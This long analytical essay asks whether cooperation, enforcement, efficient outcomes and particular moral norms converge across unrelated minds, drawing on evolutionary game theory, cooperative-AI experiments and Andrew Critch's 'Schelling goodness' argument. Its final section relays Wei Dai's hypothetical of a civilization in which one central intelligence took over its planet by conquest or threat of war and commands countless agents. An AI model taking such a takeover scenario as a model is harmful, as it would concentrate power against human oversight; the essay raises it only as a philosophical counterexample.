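If enforcement converges, it should have evolved separately in different lineages. In *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation*, Ågren, Davies and Foster (2019) reviewed cooperation at every scale of life, from genes within a genome to partnerships between species, and found that it often relies on mechanisms that suppress selfish behaviour. For example, honeybee workers eat eggs laid by other workers, and cells silence stretches of DNA that would otherwise copy themselves throughout the genome. These two mechanisms evolved independently, and neither requires a concept of punishment.

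The review uses "enforcement" more broadly than this report uses "enforcement logic". In one of its examples, offspring usually inherit mitochondria, the structures that power their cells, from only one parent, which prevents mitochondria from two parents from competing within the same cell. This removes the opportunity to be selfish, whereas reciprocity and punishment respond to selfishness. Biological evidence strongly supports the claim that lasting cooperation needs some protection against defectors, but gives less support to the claim that this protection always takes the form of reciprocity or punishment.

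Human societies vary in how they punish. Garfield and colleagues (2023), in *Norm violations and punishments across human societies*, coded ethnographies of 131 largely non-industrial societies for punishments of adultery, rape, religious violations, offences involving food, and cowardice in war. They distinguished reputational punishment, material punishment (loss of property), physical punishment and execution. Reputational punishment was associated with egalitarianism and an absence of stored food. Material punishment was associated with stored food, and execution, more weakly, with social stratification. Historically related societies did not punish in noticeably similar ways, which suggests that methods change quickly and adapt to local conditions.

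This pattern fits the idea of a common function served by different means. But societies also punish some religious offences and some cases of adultery that harm nobody's fishing, irrigation or defence, so punishment does not necessarily protect cooperation in these activities.

The motive for punishing may be specifically human. In *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003) cite laboratory and field evidence that people punish non-cooperators even when they will not meet them again. In *Evolution of Strong Reciprocity*, Bowles and Gintis attribute this to a predisposition to punish those who break norms that benefit the group, even when doing so leaves the punisher worse off. A purely selfish agent would punish only when it expected to benefit.

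### Invasion by neutral mutants

The first serious difficulty for convergence on a strategy is that no strategy is secure. Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once almost everyone uses it, any small group of mutants does strictly worse. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) showed in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* that no strategy without randomization meets this standard, because some mutants behave exactly like the majority when no third strategy is present. Selection cannot remove these mutants, and their presence may allow other mutants to spread.

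In a village where everyone plays tit-for-tat without mistakes, a few families might begin to cooperate unconditionally. Since nobody defects, both kinds of family earn 3, and the number of unconditional cooperators drifts up or down by chance. This drift can erode the readiness to retaliate that made cooperation possible. Suppose a permanent defector then arrives. At δ = 0.9, he averages 1.4 against tit-for-tat and 5 against unconditional cooperators. He does better than 3, and defection spreads, if unconditional cooperators make up more than about 44 percent of the village.

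Drift can undermine defection as well. In a population of defectors, a neutral mutant might defect first and then copy the other player. If such mutants exceed about 10 percent of the population at δ = 0.9, a new mutant that cooperates twice before starting to copy will do better than the defectors. García and van Veelen report that every equilibrium of the repeated game can be undermined by some such sequence of mutants. In their simulations, strategies could have memories of any size, and populations cycled between cooperation and defection. They conclude that cleverer players would not end the cycles, and that how new strategies arise matters more.

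This only appears to contradict the 1997 theorem about the robustness of retaliation, because the two results concern different disturbances. Bendor and Swistak's result is about how large a share a strategy needs to resist invaders, while García and van Veelen's is about whether a long series of small changes, some of them neutral, can eventually displace it. A strategy can therefore be hard to displace in a single invasion and still be displaced gradually. *Types of evolutionary stability and the problem of cooperation* (Bendor and Swistak, 1995) had distinguished kinds of stability to address a similar apparent conflict between Axelrod's claim that tit-for-tat is stable and Boyd and Lorberbaum's proof.

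The result changes if players sometimes defect by accident, because tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators then behave differently and selection can act on the difference. Robert Boyd showed in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* that a strategy can then be evolutionarily stable if it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of events. Permanent defection also meets this condition, so stability does not guarantee convergence on reciprocity.

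The outcome could also depend on how often new strategies appear and how much they differ from existing ones. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) reports that evolution leads reciprocators to the highest payoff when mutants are common and may use any strategy based only on the previous round. García and van Veelen seem right to emphasize how players explore, but a prediction that depends on the pattern of exploration doesn't apply to all minds.

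### Enforcement does not choose what it enforces

A village could prevent the erosion of tit-for-tat by punishing people who cooperate with defectors, but tit-for-tat players cannot do this because they respond only to what others do to them. In *The Evolution of Norms*, Bendor and Swistak (2001) define a social norm as a rule that includes sanctions by third parties, and prove that such rules are necessary to stabilize behaviour in nearly all two-person games of strategic interest. Their proof uses a weaker form of stability, in which a sufficiently common strategy does not decline but mutants may persist. They also prove that some stable norms leave everyone worse off than necessary.

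Punishment poses a further problem in groups. If Ana answers an unknown family's overfishing by overfishing herself, she hurts everyone who held back. She could fine the offender instead, but she would have to give something up to do it, and her neighbours would benefit without giving up anything. A family that cooperates but never punishes, which game theorists call a second-order free rider, therefore does better than one that does both.

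*Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, by Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, describes two models of this problem that Boyd and Richerson published in 1992. In the first, punishment makes free riders cooperate in later rounds. If a lone punisher gains more from their future cooperation than she loses by punishing them, punishers increase in number while they are rare. Once punishers are common, cooperators who leave punishment to others do better than they do. As punishers become scarcer, free riding becomes advantageous again. The population settles into a mixture of all three types, with a good deal of cooperation.

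In the second model, punishers also punish anyone who fails to punish, and this can stabilize any behaviour. In a hypothetical example, ten families follow a rule that each must burn its best fishing net every spring, at a cost of 2. Each family fines anyone who breaks the rule and anyone who fails to fine a rule-breaker. A fine costs the offender 1 and the family imposing it 0.5. A family that keeps its net saves 2 but pays nine fines. A family that burns its net but doesn't fine an offender saves 0.5 but pays at least eight fines. Nobody gains by deviating, even though every family is 2 poorer each year than it would be without the rule. These incentives don't depend on whether the rule benefits the group, so the same fines could also enforce a useful rule, such as a closed fishing season.

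Krasnow and colleagues doubt that people punish those who fail to punish, and think theorists gave up on the first model too soon. They modified it so that agents punish only some of the time, remember who has punished them, and belong to several groups. Cooperation and punishment then evolved by individual selection, even in sizeable groups. This explains how punishing could be a net benefit to the punisher. But their agents could punish only free riders, so the simulation doesn't explain why punishment would target free riders rather than cooperators.

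Henrich and Boyd offer another solution to the second-order problem. In their model, people copy both successful individuals and common behaviour. Without punishment, copying common behaviour could sustain cooperation only if it had more weight than copying success, and that would prevent useful innovations from spreading. Punishment can be sustained with much less weight on common behaviour, because punishers lose out only when somebody fails to cooperate. If people fail to cooperate by mistake 1 percent of the time, and punishing reduces a person's payoff by a quarter as much as being punished does, the required weight is about 0.25 percent. Each further layer of punishment is used less often and requires less weight, until even a very weak tendency to conform is enough.

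A tendency to copy common behaviour makes stable punishment much easier to explain, but it doesn't make cooperative norms more likely than others, because it also preserves the punishment of harmless behaviour. Henrich and Boyd rely on a further process, cultural group selection, in which cooperative groups succeed and their norms spread to other groups. In their account, the norm's content therefore comes from competition between groups rather than from enforcement.

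People enforce harmful norms in the laboratory. Abbink and colleagues (2017), in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, changed the usual experiment, in which members of a group decide how much to contribute to a common fund, so that contributions lost money for the group as well as for the contributor. When players could punish one another, they contributed more and the group earned less. In a second experiment, most participants judged it socially inappropriate not to contribute, even though not contributing was best for everyone.

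The participants probably brought this norm with them from ordinary life, where contributing usually helps. The experiment refutes the idea that being able to punish is enough to lead people to a beneficial rule. It does not show that harmful norms last as long as useful ones, and groups that discovered the loss might eventually stop.

### Programs that read each other's code

Perhaps these alternatives survive only because players have to guess one another's strategies. This can be tested with games in which strategies are completely visible because each player submits a program that can read the other's program before choosing a move. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term program equilibrium for a pair of such programs where neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

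This allows cooperation even in a single prisoner's dilemma. Ana and Ben can each submit a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and otherwise defects. If Ben submits anything else, Ana's program defects, and he gets at most 1 instead of 3. But an extra space in one of the programs would make both defect. More flexible programs cooperate if they can prove that the other will cooperate with them. When two such programs meet, Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, ensures that both find the proof and cooperate. Other programs cooperate unconditionally with a small probability and otherwise simulate the opponent and copy its move.

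These programs reproduce most of the logic of reciprocity without any history of play. Instead of detecting and attributing a past offence, each program reads the other's code and bases its response on what the other would do. Because the game is played only once, the programs can't resume cooperation afterwards.

Program equilibrium also allows a huge range of outcomes. Under its folk theorem, any payoffs the players can reach by choosing their moves independently, perhaps at random, are possible in equilibrium if both do better than their minmax payoffs. The lopsided bargain of (4.2, 1.2) is one example. Ben's program always cooperates and Ana's cooperates with probability two fifths, but each defects if the other player hasn't submitted the agreed program. Ben accepts 1.2 because he can expect at most 1 if he submits anything else. Perfect transparency makes a bargain easier to enforce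 but doesn't determine whether it is fair or generous.

### A strategy, a family or a function

Tit-for-tat is a poor candidate for something that all cooperators share. It performs badly when players make mistakes, other strategies can displace it, and players can't use it where the moves differ from one meeting to the next. The larger family of nice, retaliatory and forgiving strategies is a better candidate. It has a real advantage in robustness, and we might expect to find members of it among agents who meet repeatedly in pairs, remember one another and sometimes make mistakes. But it doesn't usefully describe a cell that silences selfish DNA or a program that compares two texts.

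They share a functional requirement. Where agents could gain by defecting and nothing in their motives restrains them, something must prevent defection or make it unprofitable. For selfish players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, this is close to a logical necessity, so it should hold for minds that share no history with ours. The observer in the fishing villages would therefore have reason to look for ways of noticing overfishing and for something that the families stand to lose, but she could not infer from this requirement whether the rule they protect is a closed season or the burning of nets.

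## The view that efficient outcomes converge, and the problem of dividing the gains

A village can keep up a wasteful practice, such as everyone burning a net each spring, by fining anyone who refuses. But it would be surprising if the practice lasted forever alongside villages that had found something better to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*, theorists at first thought evolution might help explain why players reach one equilibrium rather than another (the equilibrium selection problem). If selection reliably removed waste, unrelated populations would reach efficient outcomes whatever rules they started with.

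### Leaving a wasteful equilibrium

The stag hunt illustrates how hard it is for one player to leave a wasteful equilibrium without the other. Each of two players gets a payoff of 3 from hunting hares, whatever the other does. If both hunt stag, each gets 4, but a player who hunts stag alone gets 0.

| | Other hunts stag | Other catches hares |
|---|---|---|
| Hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Catches hares | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

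Two people who both hunt the stag are in equilibrium, and so are two people who both catch hares. Everyone would prefer the stag, but when everyone else catches hares, the first person to hunt it goes hungry.

Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, described a mutant that avoids this problem by using what Robson called a secret handshake. Suppose everyone in the village catches hares, and a few newcomers start wearing a feather, which costs nothing. Newcomers hunt stag with anyone who wears a feather and catch hares with everyone else. They earn 3 each when paired with an ordinary villager, who also earns 3, and 4 each when paired with another newcomer. However rare they are, the newcomers therefore never do worse than the villagers and sometimes do better, so their numbers grow until the whole village hunts stag. An impostor who wears a feather but catches hares earns only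 3 when paired with a newcomer, so nobody gains by faking the signal.

In a prisoner's dilemma played once, the handshake works only for a while. Newcomers who wear a feather and cooperate with other feather wearers earn 3 from one another, while the defectors around them earn 1. But an impostor who wears a feather and defects earns 5, so impostors spread and cooperation collapses. If the game is repeated, the newcomers can respond to an impostor by defecting from then on, and the impostor gains only once. Robson concluded that in the repeated game the evolution of cooperation seems "ultimately inevitable".

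The argument depends on a signal that nobody is already using. If half the villagers happened to wear feathers, a newcomer would often hunt the stag with someone who was after hares. Talk can replace the feather, but only if people have reason to believe it. Amaya (2004) modelled players who exchange messages before a coordination game and slowly adjust their behaviour. They end up at the efficient outcome if the game is self-signalling, which roughly means that a player wants others to believe she will hunt the stag only when she really will. Suppose instead that hare catchers did better when others hunted the stag, because there was less competition for hares. Everyone would then announce a stag hunt whatever they planned, and nobody would learn anything from the announcement. Amaya found that both the efficient and the inefficient outcome are stable in games that are not self-signalling.

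### Signalling with the moves of the game

In a repeated game, players don't need feathers as a signal, because an unexpected move can be one. Fudenberg and Maskin used this idea in 1990 to argue that evolution favours efficiency. Maskin (2009), in *Evolution, Cooperation, and Repeated Games*, illustrates it with an example that also works with Ana and Ben's payoffs. Everyone in a population holds back in one season and overfishes in the next, and anyone whose partner breaks the pattern overfishes permanently. They average 2 instead of the 3 they would earn by always holding back. If nobody makes mistakes, no mutant can do better, because one that breaks the pattern ends up with 1 and one that keeps to it earns the same 2 as everyone else.

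Now suppose that people occasionally make mistakes. Once a mistake breaks the pattern, two ordinary villagers overfish for ever and earn 1 a season. A mutant could behave like them until the pattern breaks, and then hold back for one season. If its partner does too, both hold back from then on. If not, the mutant overfishes permanently. Against an ordinary villager, the mutant loses 1 in that one season, which makes almost no difference to a patient player. Against its own kind, it earns 3 a season after a break instead of 1. The mutant therefore spreads, and the wasteful pattern disappears.

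The general theorem covers repeated games between two players whose positions are interchangeable, when players are patient and mistakes are rare. In these games, an evolutionarily stable strategy must earn at least approximately the lowest payoff that either player gets in any outcome with the largest possible total. In Ana and Ben's game, only (3, 3) reaches the largest total, 6, so a stable strategy must cooperate almost all the time. "Efficient" here means reaching the largest total, which is stricter than the usual meaning and excludes the lopsided bargain of (4.2, 1.2), whose total is 5.4. Stable strategies that achieve full cooperation exist. Win-stay, lose-shift is one with Maskin's payoffs, though not with Ana and Ben's.

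Bernergård (2010), in *Evolution and Cooperation in Noisy Repeated Games*, divides the reasoning into two steps. First, mistakes make people carry out punishments, so strategies with milder punishments can replace those with harsh ones. Second, once punishments are mild, a mutant risks little by trying to move to something better. Bernergård also lists the special assumptions of Fudenberg and Maskin's 1990 version: players care only about their average payoff over an endless future, strategies have finite complexity, and mistakes are so rare that they matter only for breaking ties. Fudenberg and Maskin meant their results to be suggestive, not definitive.

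These assumptions explain an apparent contradiction with Boyd's proof that permanent defection can be evolutionarily stable when players make mistakes. If players discount the future, a mutant that shows restraint for a season against a defector lowers its own payoff, and when such mutants are very rare, it almost never meets another one to make up the loss. The loss doesn't matter if players care only about their average payoff over an infinite game. The case for efficiency is therefore strongest when players are so patient that trying to cooperate barely reduces the payoff they care about.

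### Counting the cost of complexity

In *Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata*, a discussion paper for work they published in 1992, Binmore and Samuelson (1991) reached the same conclusion by treating strategies as simple machines with a limited number of internal states. A machine that always defects needs one state. Permanent retaliation needs two, one for cooperating and one for retaliating. Their modified definition of stability favors machines with higher average payoffs and, when payoffs are equal, machines with fewer states. They found that only utilitarian outcomes, those with the largest total payoff, can survive, even in populations that contain several kinds of machine.

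The result depends heavily on when complexity counts against a machine. Volij (*In defense of DEFECT*, 2001) applied the standard definition of evolutionary stability to the same machines and found that only the machine that always defects is stable. A mutant that can signal and recognize its own kind needs extra states. Under Binmore and Samuelson's definition, the extra states don't matter if the mutant has a higher average payoff over all its meetings, and it does because it sometimes meets another mutant. Under the standard definition, the extra states are a disadvantage whenever the mutant meets a defector, because the payoffs in those meetings are equal, and a rare mutant meets almost only defectors.

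Volij also showed why machines that cooperate are unstable under the standard definition. For any such machine, there is another with the same number of states that behaves identically when the two meet but ignores its partner's moves. This second machine can spread by chance, and the simple defector can then exploit it, much as unconditional cooperators erode tit-for-tat. In another variant that Volij discusses, a small positive penalty for complexity and a weaker definition of stability allow approximately any symmetric payoff between permanent defection and full cooperation. Because closely related assumptions about simplicity can lead to full efficiency, no cooperation, or almost anything in between, I'd be wary of citing Binmore and Samuelson's theorem as evidence about minds in general.

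### Random errors and the safe outcome

The mutants in these arguments follow a well-designed plan. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob 1993) and *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young 1993) instead examine what happens when people repeatedly make random errors over a very long time. In both models, people mostly choose the best response to what others have recently done. Errors occasionally move the population from one equilibrium to another, and the models predict which equilibrium it will occupy most of the time when errors are very rare.

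A simplified version with ten villagers shows how this can favour an inefficient outcome. Every season the villagers form random pairs to play the stag hunt. Each chooses whatever would have paid best against the village's choices in the previous season, but has a 1 percent chance of doing the opposite by mistake. If others hunt the stag with probability p, hunting it pays 4p on average and catching hares pays 3. Hunting the stag pays more only if p is above 3/4, so at least eight of the ten must have hunted it last season.

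If everyone catches hares, eight people have to make a mistake in the same season before the village switches to the stag. That happens about once in 200 trillion seasons. If everyone hunts the stag, three mistakes are enough to send the village back to hares, which happens about once in 9,000 seasons. In the long run, the village therefore spends nearly all its time catching hares and earning 3, even though everyone would rather have 4.

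Catching hares is the risk-dominant equilibrium, meaning that it is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt the stag or catch hares. She can expect 3 from hares and 2 from the stag. Young found that in games with two players and two choices, the favoured equilibria are essentially the risk-dominant ones, but this is not true of games in general.

These models select the equilibrium that is hardest for errors to upset, which is sometimes the efficient one. For example, patient retaliators do better than permanent defectors even when they make up only a small share of the population, so a few errors can start cooperation, but it takes a great many to end it. The prediction may change again with a larger set of strategies. Volij let players choose among all machines up to a fixed size, with ties broken in favour of simpler machines, and found that the population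 ends in permanent defection however errors are distributed.

The predictions also concern an extremely long run. In a village of 100 stag hunters, at least 25 would have to err in the same season before the rest had any reason to switch. At an error rate of 1 percent, that happens less than once in a trillion trillion seasons, so an observer would see whichever equilibrium the village started in.

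Bergin and Lipman (1996) raised a more basic objection in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*. They proved that a theorist can make the long-run prediction approximate any pattern that could persist without errors, by choosing suitable small error rates that vary from one situation to another. In the village of ten, suppose stag hunters err once in a million choices, while hare catchers still err once in a hundred. In any given season, a village of hare catchers is then nearly 40 times as likely to switch as a village of stag hunters, so the village spends most of its time hunting the stag.

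Theorists have tried to justify particular patterns of error. *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) discusses a model by van Damme and Weibull in which players can take more care to avoid mistakes, and concludes that the model favours the risk-dominant equilibrium because players focus on how much they stand to lose. Someone who catches hares by mistake among stag hunters loses 1, while someone who hunts the stag by mistake among hare catchers loses 3. People who take more care to avoid larger losses would err less often when the village catches hares, which makes that equilibrium even harder to leave. But people might also experiment more when they are doing badly, which would favour the stag.

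The two groups of models reach different results mainly because they allow newcomers to do different things. Robson's mutant hunts the stag only with someone who wears a feather, so it never hunts alone. A villager who errs goes after the stag with whoever she meets and usually gets nothing. Lasting partnerships matter too. In Fudenberg and Maskin's model, a mutant whose partner ignores its signal loses one season out of a long relationship, while a villager who has a new partner every season takes a new loss with each attempt. We should therefore expect efficient outcomes among patient agents who deal with the same partners for a long time and lose little by proposing a change. We have much less reason to expect them in large, anonymous populations where people follow common practice and have no good way of finding others who would like to change it.

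### Many divisions are efficient

Even where selection removes waste, it may not settle who gets what. In the prisoner's dilemma, the efficient outcomes lie along the outer edge of the payoff region, from (1, 4.33) through (3, 3) to (4.33, 1). Of these, (3, 3) has the largest total, but only because Ben loses more than Ana gains when she exploits him. If Ana and Ben could hold back every season and then hand fish to each other, they could divide the total of 6 however they liked, and a split of (4.9, 1.1) would waste no more than an equal one. An efficient arrangement can therefore leave one party, perhaps a human one, with almost none of the gains.

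Disagreement over how to divide the gains can also keep an inefficient outcome stable. Maskin gives an example in which the efficient outcomes are (1, 4) and (4, 1), each totalling 5, and the players can also settle for (2, 2). In his stable strategy both players settle for (2, 2), and anyone who deviates moves the pair permanently to the efficient outcome that gives the deviator 1 and the other player 4. The signalling mutant broke up the wasteful fishing pattern because both fishers were losing money during the punishment and each could gain by ending it. It would fail here because the punishment is itself efficient, so the player receiving 4 has no reason to accept a different arrangement.

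Communication prevents some of these failures. *Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* (Heller and Kuzmics, 2020) studies coordination games in which players talk first and each knows only her own preferences. It considers only equilibria that the players would not agree to abandon. In these equilibria, players always coordinate, and they choose the outcome they both prefer whenever there is one. When they prefer different outcomes, these conditions do not determine which player gets the one she prefers.

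### Binmore on fairness

Ken Binmore, the economist who worked with Samuelson on the machines, proposed in his 2005 book *Natural Justice* that fairness norms evolved as a way to choose one efficient equilibrium among many. He thinks all human societies share the deep structure of fairness, much as linguists have suggested that all languages share a universal grammar. That structure is a version of John Rawls's original position, a thought experiment in which people choose social arrangements without knowing which person they will turn out to be. To reason this way, Ana has to compare being Ana with being Ben, so she needs a rate for weighing his gains against hers. Binmore argues that these rates come from culture and vary between societies.

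Binmore thinks this reasoning leads people to equalize their weighted gains when nobody outside the relationship can enforce a bargain. Suppose Ana and Ben can transfer fish to each other. Permanent overfishing would give each of them 1, and cooperation would give them 6 in total, so they have a gain of 4 to divide. If their culture gives them equal weight, each gains 2 and they end up at (3, 3). If its weights make Ana's gain three times Ben's, she gains 3 and he gains 1, so they end up at (4, 2).

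This theory makes testable predictions once the weights are known. If a better fishing ground raised the gains from 4 to 8 and the weights stayed the same, the second culture should give Ana 6 and Ben 2. But an observer who can choose the weights after seeing the division can fit almost any efficient outcome. Two societies could share Binmore's entire structure while one treated a group of people as equals and the other gave them almost nothing. Binmore expects culture to adjust the weights over time until the fair division is roughly what people could have got by bargaining, in which case a shared sense of fairness would not protect a weak party for long.

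Herbert Gintis and Bowles argued that people punish others even at a loss to themselves, and Gintis has criticized Binmore for explaining moral behaviour as enlightened self-interest in repeated dealings. They disagree about why people follow fairness norms, so Gintis could be right even if Binmore has correctly described the structure of those norms. It is more doubtful that the structure extends beyond humans, because Binmore traces it to the way ancestral foragers shared food as insurance against bad luck. An agent without that history may have no use for the original position.

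### Cooperative agents that disagree about what is fair

Agents that are willing to cooperate can still fail to do so because they disagree about what a good division is. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, using artificial agents that learn by trial and error. Their simplest example is an asymmetric version of the game Bach or Stravinsky, in which two players want to attend the same concert and both get 0 if they choose different ones. The table shows three ways of coordinating.

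| Arrangement | First player | Second player | Total | Smaller payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose Bach | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both choose Stravinsky | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| A shared coin toss decides | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

Someone who wants the largest total will choose Bach. Someone who cares most about the worse-off player will choose Stravinsky, and someone who maximizes the product of the players' gains, as in John Nash's bargaining theory, will toss the coin. All three arrangements are efficient, and each follows from an impartial principle. If two agents apply different principles without consulting each other, one may go to Bach while the other goes to Stravinsky, and both get nothing. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement.

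Stastny and colleagues trained agents in four environments. Two of them, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game about collecting coins on a grid, have one obvious way to cooperate. The other two were the repeated concert game and a new coin game, in which the arrangement with the largest total payoff favors one player over the other. Some agents used a learning method that accounts for how the partner learns. Others used a variant of tit-for-tat that tries to maximize a chosen measure of joint welfare and punishes a partner it classifies as defecting. The researchers then paired agents that had trained separately, as might happen if two companies built negotiating systems without consulting each other. They gave a pair the top score if it did as well as possible by any one of the welfare measures in the test.

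The separately trained agents typically cooperated when there was one obvious way to do so. In the other environments, they did slightly worse when they shared a welfare measure and much worse when they did not. Enforcement made matters worse in the new coin game, because an agent that wanted the largest total payoff sometimes classified its partner's attempts to reduce inequality as defection and punished them. A conditional strategy that correctly identifies defection in a prisoner's dilemma can therefore misclassify actions based on a different idea of fairness as defection in other games.

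To remedy this, Stastny and colleagues gave agents a set of acceptable welfare measures instead of a single one. An agent that notices its partner following a different measure picks again at random from its own set, and it punishes only behaviour that fits none of the measures. In the concert game, these agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no measure in common. The experiments were small, and the tit-for-tat agents knew each other's payoffs exactly, which real negotiators rarely do. But the results show that agents can aim to cooperate and have a way to enforce cooperation, and still lose most of the gains because they disagree about how to divide them.

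However, a flexible agent, which accepts either the largest total or a more equal division, will end up with the more equal one whenever its partner accepts nothing else. This gives developers a reason to build agents that insist on one principle, and two such agents with different principles get nothing. Agents could adopt a further rule for deciding which principle to follow, but they might disagree about that rule too.

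## The view that some particular norms converge

Britain drives on the left and France on the right, and traffic flows in both. Nobody expects unrelated societies to choose the same side. Suppose that when two drivers meet, each gets 1 if both keep to their left or both keep to their right, and 0 otherwise. Swapping "left" and "right" leaves this game unchanged, so the payoffs favour neither side. Once more than half of the drivers keep left, a newcomer does best to keep left too, so a habit that began by accident can become permanent. If ten isolated societies each started with a coin toss, all ten would end up on the same side about once in 500 tries.

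The ten societies would still share the rule of driving on whichever side others do. But anyone who thinks that a more specific norm converges has to find one whose opposite works worse, for reasons that don't depend on local history. A rule against theft is a natural candidate, since praising theft would seem to cause a village a problem that driving on the left does not.

### A question for every civilization

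The AI researcher Andrew Critch defended this view in February 2026. His essay *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* builds on the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point, an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it. In Critch's example, two friends have agreed to meet in Paris during the day tomorrow, but the phone network fails before they name a place or an hour. Critch expects both to go to the Eiffel Tower at noon. They can be more confident if each knows that the other knows about the failure, and so on, because each then knows that the other is also guessing. Critch thinks the friends should be more confident still if ten strangers join the game, since the most common choice in a large group is easier to predict than one person's choice. People who are reluctant to risk a wasted trip then become more willing to go, which gives everyone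 else more reason to go.

Critch applies the same reasoning to moral questions. For any population and any question with a fixed set of answers, he defines what he calls the Schelling version of the question, which is roughly this:

> Which answer would be most common if the members of the population had to reply separately, and they all knew that they were all trying to match the most common reply?

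In the cosmic version, the population includes every plausible kind of intelligent civilization, and the only permitted answers are "good" and "bad". These beings share no history, so they can rely only on what any successful civilization would know. Critch uses "bad" to mean that something counts against an act, other things being equal, which allows for exceptions in war or emergencies. His claim about stealing concerns what these beings would say if they were trying to agree. He doesn't claim that they all think stealing is bad, since a single human who disagreed would refute that.

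Critch gives special weight to norms that help at every scale, whether among the members of a group, among groups, or among groups of groups. Such norms can spread as groups multiply and combine. Civilizations that have them should also tend to grow larger, and so make up more of the population whose answers count.

His main example is stealing. He defines it as taking something across the resource boundaries of an agent that is capable of coordinating with others, without permission, in a way that predictably upsets expectations about who controls what. Critch then argues in five steps:

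1. Anything that maintains plans, supplies and boundaries needs some of them to stay stable, and stealing disrupts them. This is as true of a cell, whose chemical pathways must not interfere with one another too much, as it is of a civilization. Most civilizations, weighted by population, would therefore probably develop some norm against stealing.
2. It is hard to imagine a civilization that openly praises stealing, because each part of it would have to spend heavily on guarding its supplies against all the others. The exceptions seem to require either a civilization whose parts have no plans of their own or a different meaning of "stealing".
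3. This difference is easy to notice. The argument against stealing is short and general, while the argument for it needs contrived assumptions.
4. Beings who are looking for the answer that others will give will notice the difference, expect others to notice it, and settle on "bad".
5. "Stealing is bad" is therefore the cosmic Schelling answer.

He uses the same reasoning to conclude that mutually beneficial trade is good, and he expects equally simple arguments against lying and killing and for honesty and healing. He is more cautious about norms that depend on human biology. For example, he guesses that the cosmic answer condemns punishing men for having loving relationships with other men, but the argument would have to involve sex, love and maleness, which may mean little to other kinds of beings.

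The argument depends most on its fourth step, in which civilizations try to match the majority answer. Suppose 60 percent of them would call stealing bad in their own opinion, and all of them know this. If they then try to match the majority, all of them should say "bad". They have no such majority to start from on the driving rule. But the same step would amplify a majority that existed for poor reasons, and respondents can also misjudge where the majority lies. In one of Critch's examples, 10 percent of the population judges something good for a simple reason, 20 percent judges it bad for a simple reason, and 70 percent judges it good for a reason that is hard to understand. Someone who knows only the simple reasons might wrongly guess that the answer is "bad".

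A cosmic answer is also more likely to exist because the question allows only two answers. Critch points out that an exact tie is very unlikely, and that if 50.1 percent of the population chose "good", then "good" would be the answer, even though almost half of all civilizations would have got it wrong. A norm converges in an interesting sense only if nearly everyone gives the same answer, and Critch allows that agreement might level off well before that.

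### Recognizing, endorsing and adhering to a norm

Critch distinguishes three things that a civilization can do with a norm. It recognizes the norm if it can work out that others would settle on it. It endorses the norm if it tells its own members or outsiders that the norm is good. It adheres to the norm if it makes some effort to behave accordingly. A civilization might recognize a norm without endorsing or adhering to it, and a hypocritical one endorses a norm without adhering to it.

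Critch says he grew up around communities where most people were having premarital sex, but where anyone trying to match the other answers on a survey would have called it bad. He goes further and imagines a norm that 1 percent of the cosmic population follows and the other 99 percent have never adopted. That norm could still be the cosmic Schelling answer if its advantages were easy to work out and hardly anyone followed the opposite norm.

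Critch's essay uses the word "norm" in an unusual sense, for any statement that some behaviour is good or bad, whether or not anyone follows it. One of his examples is that it is good to eat uranium with applesauce on Tuesdays at 3:05 pm. If his argument works, it shows that many minds would recognize the same answer, which is a convergence of concepts but not of behaviour or motives.

Critch argues that a civilization has reason to respect widely recognizable norms, because it will find more partners, avoid wasting resources on permanent hostility, and seem worth dealing with to outsiders. These are familiar benefits of repeated interaction, and they matter only to agents that expect further dealings and care about them. One commenter replied that the simplest answer to "Should you follow your own morality or the cosmic Schelling answer?" is "your own". Critch thought this sounded reasonable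 and said the cosmic answer should be one consideration among others.

Recognition can also diverge from morality because the focal answer can reflect who has power. Another commenter observed that people in a dictatorship, if asked on the street what should happen to an opponent of the regime, might settle on execution as the safe answer. Coercion would be harder between distant civilizations, though the commenter did not think it impossible.

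### Theft inside and outside the group

Many societies condemn theft from neighbours but tolerate or admire theft from outsiders. A commenter on Critch's essay argued that such a society would find his question unnatural because it combines two different acts. The commenter thought that if Critch asked about them separately, respondents would naturally agree that stealing from the group is bad and stealing from outsiders is good.

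Critch agreed that splitting questions in different ways is important, but not that it would produce the second verdict. In his view, stealing between groups is still stealing, only at a larger scale, where the groups are members of a larger system that can flourish through trade or be ruined by conflict. He conceded that it might be *better* to steal from outsiders than from one's own group, perhaps because groups deal with outsiders less often.

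The commenter then pointed out that law enforcement is harder at larger scales. This is a serious difficulty, because conditions that sustain restraint at one scale can fail at the next. Suppose neighbours in a fishing village have a 90 percent chance of meeting again next season, while families from two distant villages have a 30 percent chance. With Ana and Ben's payoffs, full restraint requires at least a 50 percent chance of meeting again. Neighbours can then sustain a norm against taking each other's fish, but families from different villages cannot, even though everyone would gain if they did. Critch's reply shows that a norm against raiding would benefit the larger system, but not that anything leads the system to adopt it.

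### A civilization with no use for the concept

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory and ethics, raised a different problem. When he programs with AI agents, he routinely shuts down an agent that has gone wrong and takes back the resources he gave it. He imagined a whole civilization run this way, in which countless agents all serve one central intelligence that took over its planet by conquest or by mergers under threat of war. Such a civilization might think stealing is good, because waiting for permission wastes resources, or it might never think about stealing at all. Dai concluded that the norm against stealing depends on two contingent facts about humans. We cannot give everyone the same values, and we gain only so much by seizing resources because we cannot create loyal agents to make full use of them.

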